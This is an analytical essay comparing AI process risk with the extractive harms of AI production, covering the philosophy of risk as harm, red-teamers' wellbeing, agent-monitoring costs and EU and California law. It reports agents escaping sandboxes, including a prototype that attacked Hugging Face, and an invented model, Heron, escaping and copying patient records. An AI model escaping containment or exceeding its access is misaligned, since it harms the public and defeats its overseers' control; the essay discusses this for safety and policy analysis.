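In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining AI safety as all research that aims to reduce harm from developing or using AI, including harm to data workers and the environment during training. They find that safety researchers tend to describe their goal more narrowly, as preventing catastrophes from future systems. AI ethics, by contrast, seems to be about harm people already suffer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the usual boundaries are arbitrary. They are mostly right about harm done during production, but one boundary marks a real difference.

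### Possible or actual, future or present

Process risk sometimes becomes actual harm, as it did when a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Conversely, extraction often works by raising the probability of an injury. A tantalum miner who comes home unhurt has still worked in a mine that could have collapsed. The turbines in Memphis may make their neighbours more likely to fall ill, though nobody can say which ones. That pollution is an externality rather than an extractive harm, but a miner who breathes dust at work runs a similar risk, and his is extractive because he supplies an input.

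The contrast between possible and actual harm is more useful for describing the evidence. Mining has killed people, while no model has taken over a company. But this comparison covers only the worst cases on each side, and a single serious incident could change it.

Dividing the harms into future and present ones confuses when a danger begins with when somebody gets hurt. A person who inhales fumes at 20 may become ill at 50. Similarly, a dangerous model puts people at risk from the day its developer stores the weights, even if nobody steals them until three years later. Both kinds also include harms that have already happened and harms that depend on projects nobody has started, such as a new mine or a more capable model.

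### Who suffers, and whether anyone intended it

The number of people harmed doesn't reliably distinguish process risk, which supposedly threatens everyone, from extraction, which supposedly burdens particular groups. When one of Anthropic's models opened somebody's private data, it harmed a single person. Extraction can reach far more people, since companies have copied text from more writers than anyone could list.

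This contrast is partly true. A company can usually find out in advance whose labour, land or water it will use, so it can ask farmers for consent before taking their water. It can't get consent from the people an escaped agent will harm, because nobody knows where the agent will go. But a mining company that knows every village near its site still doesn't know which miner will die in a landslide.

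Intention does not clearly separate extraction from process risk. Companies plan to use labour and ore, but they usually don't intend the resulting harm, just as they don't plan for a model to escape. A company that commissions labels for violent images wants the labels and gains nothing from the labellers' nightmares. Similarly, OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking skills and gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face. Both harms were side effects of something the company did on purpose. Some process risk isn't accidental, since thieves and malicious insiders act deliberately.

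Low pay is harder to dismiss as a side effect, because the company keeps the money it withholds from workers. But companies can also profit from process risk by spending too little on security and leaving the public to bear the danger.

### Whether the harm depends on the model

The remaining difference is whether the harm depends on what the model does. Suppose a training run fails and produces a model that can write only gibberish. The miners, the labellers and the people who share their water with the data centre are just as badly off as if the training had succeeded. But the model can't break into anyone's computers, and a thief who copied its weights would gain nothing.

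To tell the two kinds of harm apart, it is better to ask whether a harm depends on what the model does or can do. Asking only about its behaviour would leave out theft. The model does nothing while someone copies its weights, and the thief decides how to use them afterwards, but the harm still depends on what the model can do.

Even this version has exceptions. People who test a model by provoking harmful answers have to read them, so how unpleasant their work is depends partly on what the model writes. An agent that takes a thousand steps to finish a task uses more electricity than one that takes ten.

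Harms that have nothing to do with the model's abilities are not always extractive. An electrician's burnt hand, for example, is usually an ordinary workplace injury.

### Three changes to an invented model

A hypothetical company trains a model called Heron in a dry valley. A contractor pays 400 people $2 an hour to label violent text for the model, and some of them have nightmares. The data centre takes water from local farmers on terms they can't negotiate, and its gas turbines pollute the air. Heron is very good at hacking. During training, it escapes from its sandbox and copies 300 patients' records from a clinic. The company then uses it internally for several months before a planned release.

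If Heron had been perfectly behaved and secure from the start, it would never have left its sandbox, nobody could have stolen it, and no employee could have misused it. Protection against misuse is necessary because a perfectly obedient model would help a malicious employee. The patients' records would have stayed private, but the labellers would still have earned $2 an hour, the farmers would still have lost their water, and the air would still have been dirty.

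Now suppose Heron has its faults again, but everyone who supplies an input is treated fairly. The contractor pays good wages and tells applicants what they will have to read. The farmers freely agree to a fair price for their water, and a clean power supply replaces the turbines. These changes remove the extractive harm. A labeller may still have nightmares, but if she had a real choice and fair terms, they are a workplace injury rather than an extractive harm. The process risk is the same as before, except that fair pay might make a few insiders less willing to help a thief. Heron still copies the patients' records.

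The patients never agreed to this, and the farmers can't consent for them. If everyone on Earth had agreed to Heron's training, the company might not be wronging anyone by taking the risk, but Heron would still escape.

In a final variation on the original story, the company cancels Heron the day before release. By then, the labellers have had their nightmares, the farmers have lost a season's water, and the clinic's patients have lost their privacy. Cancelling still prevents some later harm of both kinds, because customers can't misuse Heron and the data centre won't need electricity and water to serve them.

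The stored weights are still dangerous, as METR warned. Deleting every copy would end that danger but wouldn't return the farmers' water. The company could compensate the farmers, but paying the public wouldn't retrieve a stolen copy.

Cancellation also raises the question of how much earlier harm belongs to Heron. The company can use the same chips for its next model. If the chips last five years and Heron occupied them for six months, dividing the harm of making them by time gives:

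Heron's share = 6 months ÷ 60 months = 10%

If the contractor's staff produced the labels only for Heron, however, all the harm from the labelling belongs to the cancelled project, unless the company reuses the labels.

| Harm or danger | Heron is well behaved and secure | Suppliers get fair terms and clean air | The company cancels Heron the day before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers' low pay | Remains | Ends | Already suffered |
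| Labellers' nightmares | Remain | May remain, but are not extractive | Already suffered |
| Farmers' loss of water | Remains | They sell it at a fair price | Already suffered |
| Turbine fumes | Remain | End | Already breathed |
| Copying of patients' records | Never happens | Still happens | Already suffered |
| Theft of the weights | Cannot happen | Still possible | Possible until the company deletes every copy |

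Making Heron safe removes the process risk but leaves the extractive harm, while treating its suppliers fairly does the reverse. Whether a harm depends on the model is therefore still the best way to distinguish the two kinds. Timing is a poor way because, as the last column shows, cancellation does not undo past injuries of either kind.

### Whether being at risk is itself a harm

Suppose instead that Heron never escapes. The company leaves the weights on a badly guarded server for a year, nobody steals them, and the company deletes them before the public hears of the model. Did the company harm people by putting them at risk?

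Philosophers call a danger a pure risk when it never leads to injury and the people exposed to it never know about it. In the central example of Bowen (2022), *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, a woman plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, and the gun doesn't fire. If the housemate found out, she might be frightened or move out, but those harms would come from learning about the risk. Bowen thinks everyone should agree that the shooter's action matters morally. The dispute is about whether it harmed the housemate.

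Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that exposure to risk can itself be a harm. Like most people in this debate, she uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a legitimate interest. According to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, she reasons that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes such a risk sets back that interest and makes them worse off. Other things being equal, we prefer not to face a chance of harm, and Finkelstein thinks that frustrating this preference harms us even if the risked harm never happens.

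If she is right, the company harmed many people by leaving Heron's weights unguarded, and process risk was an actual harm from the day it began. But every miner who worked beneath an unstable slope and got home safely would also have been harmed, so we would have to count more harm on both sides of the comparison.

It could also make a very small risk look important once enough people share it. Suppose Heron creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would cost each of 50 million people $200. If we measure the harm of being at risk by the average loss, then:

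harm to each person = $200 ÷ 10,000 = $0.02  
total harm = $0.02 × 50,000,000 = $1 million

The total is the same as underpaying Heron's 400 labellers by $2,500 each, although nobody would notice a loss of two cents. Counting the exposure also risks double counting, because an analyst would normally include the $1 million as the average loss from the attack itself and would now have to add another $1 million for the exposure.

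### The case against counting risk as harm

Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, holds that imposing a risk may be a wrong but can't be a harm. He argues that people can prefer almost anything, including danger, so Finkelstein's view makes the harm depend on individual taste. On that view, a thrill-seeker who likes the idea of a badly guarded model isn't harmed by the risk it poses. If we instead go by what people would prefer if they knew all the facts, the risk seems to disappear, because someone who knew that the gun wouldn't fire would have nothing to fear from it.

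Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer both points. A theory that bases welfare on desires must make harm depend on what each person wants, and many of its supporters like it for that reason. A person can also be fully informed about a choice without knowing its outcome. A man allergic to cherries might know only that a slice of pie has a 50% chance of making him ill, and he could still sensibly want to avoid the risk.

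Bowen himself objects that we usually want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury. He gives the example of a man who hopes for snow so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes skiing, the snow hasn't made his life any better. Likewise, being exposed to a risk we wanted to avoid doesn't make our lives worse if the injury never comes. The roulette player acted badly even if her housemate didn't want to avoid risk for its own sake, as some people may.

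Bowen also raises a problem about quantity. Suppose that an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and that one person faces a 50% chance of it and another a 25% chance. If being at risk is a harm in proportion to the chance, the first suffers 50 units and the second 25 before anything happens. If both then receive the shock, their totals are:

first person = 50 + 100 = 150  
second person = 25 + 100 = 125

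This seems wrong, because both received the same shock. Finkelstein replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each person suffers 100 in total. But then the shock makes the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, and it is hard to see why identical shocks should do different amounts of harm.

These are good reasons to side with Perry, though the debate isn't over. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou says the dominant view is that risk isn't harm, but defends the account based on desires.

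On Perry's view, if the company left the weights unguarded for a year and nobody took them, it did no harm by doing so, whereas the labellers and farmers did suffer harm. So the contrast between possible and actual harm partly holds after all when the danger never materializes. This doesn't excuse the company, which may still have wronged the public. Security is also no less urgent, because a 1% chance of a disaster is worth reducing whether or not the chance is itself a harm.

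The difference matters most where the law requires harm. Adar and R. Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often call harm a general requirement of tort law, the branch of law under which people sue for injuries. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that if liability requires harm, then imposing a risk, in the sense of a frequency of injury in a group, should be neither a tort nor a crime. A labeller with a psychological injury could meet the harm requirement, but a stranger whom Heron only put at risk could not.

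Past frequencies are also a better guide to the risks of mining than to those of a new model. An insurer can estimate one miner's risk by counting deaths among thousands of miners. A model with abilities that no earlier model had may have no comparable record, so its developers have to rely more on judgement.

### Risk as a loss of safe options

Oberdiek (2012) argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that imposing a risk needs justification because it affects an interest in autonomy, the ability to plan and pursue a life of one's own. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps on the trap. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, infers that if imposing a risk is wrong in itself, the victim's later distress can't be what makes it wrong.

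Oberdiek denies that risk is a material harm, but he says it can set back an interest that is not material. Such a setback is a harm on Feinberg's definition, and both Bowen and Rowe interpret Oberdiek as holding that risk can be harmful. A reader could describe his view as one on which risk wrongs people without harming them only by reserving the word "harm" for material losses.

Bowen's account applies better to people in the valley than to people elsewhere. Residents who live near the turbines may have no safe way to spend a day outdoors, which is a definite loss of options. Unguarded model weights don't close off any particular option for a stranger in another country. They might make every option slightly less safe, and a disaster could end all of them, but Bowen argues that risking someone's future choices is different from taking them away.

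He also objects that autonomy can't explain every case. The sleeping housemate wasn't choosing anything when the shooter pulled the trigger. Babies can't yet plan their lives, but it is clearly wrong to play Russian roulette with them. If autonomy were the whole explanation, putting only babies at risk would raise no moral problem.

### Risk as an insult to dignity

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, agrees that risks can restrict people's options but doubts that this is what makes the worst cases wrong. Placani argues that a gunman who narrowly misses you has both wronged and harmed you, because treating you as a target sets back your interest in dignity. It is incidental that you couldn't safely have stepped to the left, and he would have wronged and harmed you even if you were in a coma and had no choices to lose.

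Heidi Hurd thinks such arguments are circular. She argues that to take a risk is to risk some wrong, so the wrong can't be the risk itself. Placani replies that there are two harms. One is the insult of becoming a target, which has already happened, and the other is the injury, which may never happen.

Placani limits her main argument to people who impose a risk without consent because they want to cause harm. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on a racetrack to make a race more exciting. He means to make it more dangerous but would be devastated if anyone got hurt.

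A company that switches off a model's safeguards for a test is more like Martin than the gunman, because it increases the danger on purpose but doesn't want anyone to suffer. Placani's main argument therefore covers an employee who uses Heron to attack a hospital, even if the attack fails, but doesn't cover Heron's developer or a mine owner who ignores a dangerous slope. She accepts that reckless or negligent risks may also damage dignity. If they do, the argument could also cover the developer and the mine owner, since both would be treating other people's safety as unimportant.

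Bowen suspects that Placani has the explanation backwards. He thinks putting someone at risk is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't be the source of the duty.

### Whether a risk can affect anyone by itself

Rowe rejects all three attempts to show that risk is a harm. He thinks a risk alone can't interfere with anyone's interests, whether we understand risk as a belief or as a fact about the world.

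To show that one person's beliefs can't set back another's interests, he imagines Beth trying to shoot Adam with a revolver that she reasonably thinks holds one bullet. It holds a blank. Beth believes there is a 1 in 6 chance of killing Adam, but he is never in danger. Her action is wrong, yet her belief doesn't set back his interests. An AI company could be in a similar position if its tests overestimated a model's abilities. Leaving that model unguarded would be wrong given the company's evidence, but it would put nobody at risk.

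In Rowe's other example, Beth points a gun at Adam and connects it to a machine containing 20 lottery balls. The gun will fire if the machine draws number 13. This time the danger doesn't depend on what Beth believes. But if a perfect predictor foresaw that a different ball would come up, a guardian who knew this and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the risk itself doesn't harm Adam, though using the machine is clearly wrong.

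Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, accepts that Rowe's objections work well against risks understood as beliefs or as frequencies, at least in a world where earlier causes settle every outcome. But he thinks a risk can be a harm if we understand it as the probability an ideal reasoner would assign after learning every knowable relevant fact. Facts determine this probability, just as they determine the temperature. Hot weather can make running unsafe for a woman even if she doesn't know how hot it is, and a hidden heart condition could affect her interest in safety in the same way. If someone could predict the lottery perfectly, Adam's risk was zero all along, so the example doesn't show that real risks are harmless.

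The reply meets Rowe's objection but has a serious drawback. Wherever perfect prediction is possible, an injury that doesn't happen had no chance of happening, so a pure risk could harm nobody. In Heron's case, an ideal reasoner who knew every hacker's plans might conclude that nobody was ever going to steal the weights. The company's neglect would then have harmed no one, although the company had no way of knowing that. Rowe also argues that people usually can't discover objective risks, so a theory based on them gives little help in deciding what to do.

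Developers and mine owners have to act on the evidence they have, so ignoring evidence of a serious danger can be wrong even if the danger turns out not to have existed. Rowe accepts that imposing a risk can be wrong, but thinks it is less wrong than it would be if the risk were also a harm. On his view, the public would still have a complaint about an unguarded model that nobody steals, but a weaker one than Finkelstein supposes.

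METR's criticism of secret development is a complaint of this kind. METR objects that companies put people at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent", and argues that the public deserves to know what companies are doing about the danger. It also wants independent experts to examine those measures, and it wants companies to protect whistleblowers better. METR can make these demands without showing that being at risk is itself a harm. The labellers can make a similar complaint if nobody told them what they would have to read, and those with nightmares can add that the work has already harmed them.

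## Where protection against one adds to the other

In the Heron example, the company could make its model safe or help the labellers without doing the other. Real companies can't always separate the two. They pay people to read abusive text so that models learn to refuse it, use extra computing power to monitor agents, and keep secrets to protect their weights.

### Reading abuse so that a model will refuse it

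Kenyan workers labelled text for OpenAI because its models often produced racism and other abuse. TIME explains that this was a side effect of training the models on masses of text from the internet. ChatGPT's users saw less abuse because the labellers had read and labelled examples of it.

Workers in richer countries do similar jobs. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's interview with Sawyer, one of thousands of people who rate the output of Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. The distressing content shocked her because neither her job title nor the job description had mentioned moderation, and nobody had warned her or asked for her consent. She also had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. She blames this pressure for her panic attacks, so the content may not be the main cause.

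The raters earn $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Google replied that their feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does not "directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if that is true, testing a model is part of producing it, so the raters' burden still counts as a cost of production.

Most of this work protects people who use a released chatbot. It does little to reduce pre-deployment process risk, because a model that refuses to write hate speech could still escape from a sandbox, and someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. The two concerns overlap more directly when people test an unreleased model for dangerous behaviour.

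### When a model's output injures its testers

Red-teamers may have a harder time than moderators because they help to create the material that upsets them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testers who adopt the views and coded language of white supremacists to find out whether a model will produce racist content. They then record what the model wrote, judge how harmful it is, and start again.

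Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy with other work. American veterans who killed people in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. This is weak evidence about red-teaming, because red-teamers don't kill anyone. A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is more relevant. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though less strongly when she communicated only by text. The experiment shows that harming a simulated person can be stressful at the time, but not that it causes lasting illness.

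Direct evidence is scarce. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, write that the public knows very little about who does red-teaming or how it harms them psychologically. The testers include salaried employees, volunteers at hacking conferences and several hundred untrained online workers whom Anthropic once told to "make the AI behave badly". Companies increasingly pass the work to outside firms, often overseas, which makes it harder to trace and regulate.

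The most detailed study is *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). The researchers surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed models. They also interviewed 22 and discussed their recommendations with 14 in workshops. On average, the people surveyed rated their sleep between fair and good, and they rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. But those who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in unbroken working time account statistically for about 18% (0.43 squared) of the variation in sleep. This doesn't show that the content caused the poor sleep, since long hours alone might have done so.

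In the interviews, testers described more serious distress. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors used language. The testers' safety work was to make a model produce harmful output, and Zhang and colleagues found that the better they were at it, the worse they could feel about themselves.

Only nine of the people surveyed were red-teamers. Zhang and colleagues recruited mainly through technology companies and their contractors, and everyone surveyed had access to professional support such as therapy. The averages therefore probably understate the effects on people in less secure jobs.

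A serious injury to a tester from a model's output can fit both definitions. The model's behaviour during testing causes the injury, so the chance of it is a process risk. The injury is also an extractive harm if the tester had little say over her terms and the company keeps most of the gain. Asking whether a harm depends on the model separates most cases, but not this one. If the tester were a well-paid employee who could easily move to another team, the harm would be an ordinary workplace injury rather than an extractive one, though Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may not be free to refuse a request to red-team.

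Choosing the most perceptive testers can make the problem worse. In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), four participants in a workshop for queer AI specialists argued that queer people who label hateful text to train moderation systems face concentrated exposure to homophobic and transphobic abuse, on top of the stigma they already experience. This is four people's judgement rather than a measurement, but one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees described the same dilemma. A red team of only white men would miss things, yet repeatedly reading abuse about your own group can have long-term effects.

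### How far better conditions could help

Some working arrangements may make safety work less harmful to the people who do it. The red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful content, in sessions of about an hour and a half, whereas most of the people surveyed spent 30 to 40 hours a week. Some testers used prepared lists of prompts, and one found it reassuring not to have invented them. People with longer sessions found blurring images or covering faces more useful than people with shorter ones did. These tools don't suit every task, since one worker needed to see the whole picture to understand its context.

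All 67 workers had access to professional support services, but only 48 had used them, including five of the nine red-teamers. One worker called the sessions a waste because they weren't allowed to discuss problems outside work. Companies also have a safety reason to make this support useful, because another worker said becoming hardened to harmful material could cloud their judgement.

Some companies already recognise the problem. Pendse and colleagues report that OpenAI, in its account of its red-teaming, recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, and that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Google publishes minimum wellness standards for contractors whose staff review graphic, violent or sexual content. If Sawyer's account is accurate, companies also have to make sure such standards cover people whose job titles don't mention moderation.

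Warnings would let people avoid material they can't handle, but companies also need enough people to do the work. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) showed mock-ups of warnings and filters to 15 people who design online tasks, 11 who do them, and 3 who work for the platforms that host them. In separate one-hour sessions, they asked participants how to improve the mock-ups. Workers wanted to know what they would see, while many designers feared that a detailed warning would deter people. One worker found part of a task distressing but felt unable to skip it. Several participants thought that anyone who stopped early should receive part of the payment.

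They also disagreed about pay. One worker earned $12.50 an hour, and four others suggested $30 to $50. A designer proposed that platforms charge 2–5% more for disturbing tasks. Even if the worker received all of the increase, it would come to very little:

$12.50 × 2% = $0.25 an hour  
$12.50 × 5% ≈ $0.63 an hour

Some designers worried that a large pay increase would tempt vulnerable people to ignore the warnings. That is reasonable, but low pay doesn't protect people who already need the money. Letting them decline without losing income would be better. One platform representative suggested that a worker could turn down a harmful question and earn the same by answering five extra harmless ones, which would work only if the platform had enough harmless questions. Qian and colleagues recruited most of the workers and designers through referrals, so their study is better evidence of what participants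 disagree about than of how common each view is.

Companies could also use other models to do more of the red-teaming. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees doubted that models could replace people entirely, because testers look for failures at the edge of what the technology can do. Automated testing uses computing power, so it would shift some of the burden from testers to people living near data centres.

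### What a 20% monitoring cost means for energy use

Monitoring AI agents also takes additional computing. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covered (running models to produce output), though the proportion varied widely between tasks. Detectors that need little computing inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it generates, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more.

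For every 100 units of monitored inference:

monitoring = 20% × 100 = 20 units  
total = 100 + 20 = 120 units  
monitoring's share of the total = 20 ÷ 120 ≈ 16.7%

Under the estimate, monitoring takes a sixth of the computing used for monitoring and monitored inference together, and that total leaves out everything OpenAI doesn't monitor. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* misstates this as devoting a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing models. If a company used 1,000 units of computing and 300 were monitored inference, monitoring would add 60 units, or 6%. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* correctly explains that OpenAI is not spending 20% of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment.

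OpenAI's figure also measures computing rather than electricity. If monitoring used as much electricity per unit of computing as inference does, 100 kilowatt-hours of inference would need another 20 for monitoring. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* assumes that generating each kilowatt-hour takes 1.29 or 3.1 litres of water, depending on the site, so the extra 20 would take about 26 or 62 litres. The real amounts could be higher or lower, because monitoring may run on different chips or use them less efficiently.

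Total electricity use might not rise if a company's chips are already fully occupied, because monitoring would displace other work. The same 100 units of computing would then cover about 83 units of inference and 17 of monitoring, since 100 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83. The company would do less research, and its neighbours would bear a new burden only if it built more capacity to make up for the lost work.

The cost of monitoring can also grow while remaining a constant percentage of spending on AI agents. By late October OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400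 in October. If monitoring added 20% in both months, its cost for the median researcher would have risen from $300 to $480 a day. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI made its estimate before it extended monitoring to all this traffic, and spending is a rough guide to energy use.

The benefit could be large. OpenAI tested the improved system on a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and The Tribune reports that it could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what the attack looked like, so the system might do worse against an unfamiliar one. Still, the extra 20% seems justified for a good chance of stopping an attack like this. There is more energy to save in the 100 units of inference than in the 20 units of monitoring.

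Monitoring also requires people to review the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of the staff in monitoring centres experience burnout. OpenAI expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Such staff probably have more bargaining power than labellers in Nairobi, but outsourced reviewers could face the same problems as the labellers.

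### Which disclosures endanger security

Secrecy protects model weights, but it can also hide how a company treats its suppliers. METR accepts that transparency "does sometimes trade off against security", but its essay doesn't discuss suppliers, pay or energy use, the subjects critics of extraction most need to know about.

Companies keep much of this information private. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on openness, gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosing its main sources of licensed data. A company may withhold these names for commercial reasons, such as keeping rivals away from the same publishers, but disclosing them wouldn't help a thief steal the model's weights.

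A disclosure endangers security if it helps someone steal the weights, tamper with the model or get around its safeguards. The table applies this test to several kinds of information. Its entries are judgements about how an attack might work, not findings from actual attacks.

| Information | How it could help an attacker | What the company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Data workers' pay, hours and counselling | Hardly at all | All of it, without individuals' names |
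| Names of data contractors | Attackers could bribe or trick their staff into corrupting training data | The firms' names, but not who has access to what |
| A data centre's electricity and water use | Live figures might reveal when a large training run begins | Yearly totals |
| Sources of minerals | Hardly at all | The mines and smelters |
| Makers of servers and security equipment | Attackers could look for flaws in those products or tamper with deliveries | A summary, with details for a trusted auditor |
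| Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | Attackers could use them immediately | A general description, with details after a fix |

Most of the information that critics of extraction want is therefore safe to publish. Disclosure and security do conflict for equipment suppliers, because a foreign intelligence agency could also use the information a buyer wants about who made a server and under what conditions. An auditor could check working conditions at the factory without publishing which data centre received the servers.

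Confidentiality agreements need the same care. Pendse and colleagues note that companies encourage or require red-teamers to keep the flaws they find confidential for security reasons. Secrecy is sensible for a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, but security doesn't justify stopping a tester from discussing her pay, her hours or her panic attacks. The agreements that Sama's moderators signed went well beyond what security requires, because they covered facts about the moderators' own employment.

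Even a narrow nondisclosure agreement could prevent a tester from telling a therapist what upset her. The company could let her describe the material to a therapist bound by professional confidentiality, but not share the exact prompts.

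## What the law requires before release

A contractor has to pay the minimum wage, and a power plant may need an air permit, whether or not anyone ever sells a model. It is therefore wrong to explain production costs by saying that the law deals with AI only once a company puts a product on the market. That explanation is closer to the truth for pre-deployment process risk, although some recent laws apply to what companies do before release. If it were true for both kinds of harm, a single reform might help both the public and the suppliers.

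### When the EU AI Act begins to apply

The European Union based its AI Act on product-safety law. The Act applies to companies that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service there, under Article 2(1) of the 2024 text (*EU AI Act*, in the AGORA database of AI policy). General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* to simplify its implementation.

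Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a system is put into service or placed on the market. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Recital 25 of the preamble (available on AI Act Explorer) adds that the Act still covers any other system used for research.

The Act probably wouldn't have covered the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was only testing it and never planned to release it, so Article 2(8) would seem to exclude the test even if OpenAI had run it in Paris. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents in a sandbox. Excluded research must still comply with other EU law, so a company couldn't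 use Article 2(8) as a defence against laws on hacking or privacy.

### Whether the Act covers internal use

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act could cover most internal use, though he calls this an open question. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". On his reading, a company that gave its Dublin staff an unreleased coding agent would be putting that agent into service.

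It is harder to show that the Act covers general-purpose models before release, because Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo relies on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model combined with the software and permissions it needs to act. Companies usually build a model into a system before using it internally. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. The Act would then cover the model behind the Dublin agent too.

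Under the same recital, the obligations don't apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. A model that only schedules staff meetings would probably qualify for this exception, but one that helps build the company's next product probably wouldn't.

A company might also claim that it uses a model only for scientific research. Pistillo replies that Article 2(6) requires science to be the sole purpose. To distinguish scientific research from product development, he draws on EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats scaling up production as product development. By analogy, researchers could claim the exemption if they gave a small model a hidden fault to see whether safety training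 removed it, but a company using a model to make its chips run more efficiently could not. Pistillo admits that size is an imperfect guide, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large.

Even if he is right, a company could keep an unreleased model in California and away from its European staff. Article 2(1)(c) would apply if people in the EU used the model's output, such as its research results. If they didn't, the company might have no duties under the Act for that model, even though an escaped agent could still attack a hospital in Lyon.

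### Risks during development in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", including risk from development. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains how they can comply. Its signatories agree to manage these risks throughout a model's life, starting before it reaches the market, and to continue developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable. A company that plans to release a model may therefore have duties while developing it, but Pistillo warns that this doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that the company uses internally and never releases.

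The Code is more specific than the Act about dangers inside a company. Delaney and colleagues point out that Appendix 1.3.1 counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and that Appendix 4.4 requires protection against insiders and against models that copy their own weights. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to tell the European AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 9.3 gives signatories 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity.

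The Code binds only the companies that sign it, but other companies still have to show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues add that neither the Code nor California's law specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose. Two companies could therefore both comply but produce reports that nobody can compare.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". It doesn't cover a data labeller's nightmares or a mine collapse, because both could happen even if the finished model had no such capabilities. In effect, the definition separates process risk from extractive harm by whether the danger depends on the model.

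### The duty to document energy use

The Act does cover one cost of production, energy use. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Code of Practice includes a form for recording the figure.

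This duty requires providers to keep records but doesn't limit consumption. Providers give the documentation to the authorities on request and don't have to publish it, and Annex XI doesn't require information on water, minerals or data workers' pay. The EU is still deciding how companies should measure energy use. Bundesnetzagentur reports that the relevant technical standards are missing, so the detailed requirements are undefined. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes work on measuring consumption during development, training and use, which may lead to an energy label for AI. Article 95 encourages companies to reduce their environmental impact, but only through voluntary codes of conduct.

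Even a published total would be of little use to people living near a data centre, because a company can train a model at several sites.

Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A novelist might learn from the summary that a company had trained on a collection of books that includes hers, but the article doesn't entitle her to payment.

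### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also summarize their assessments of internal-use risk for the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

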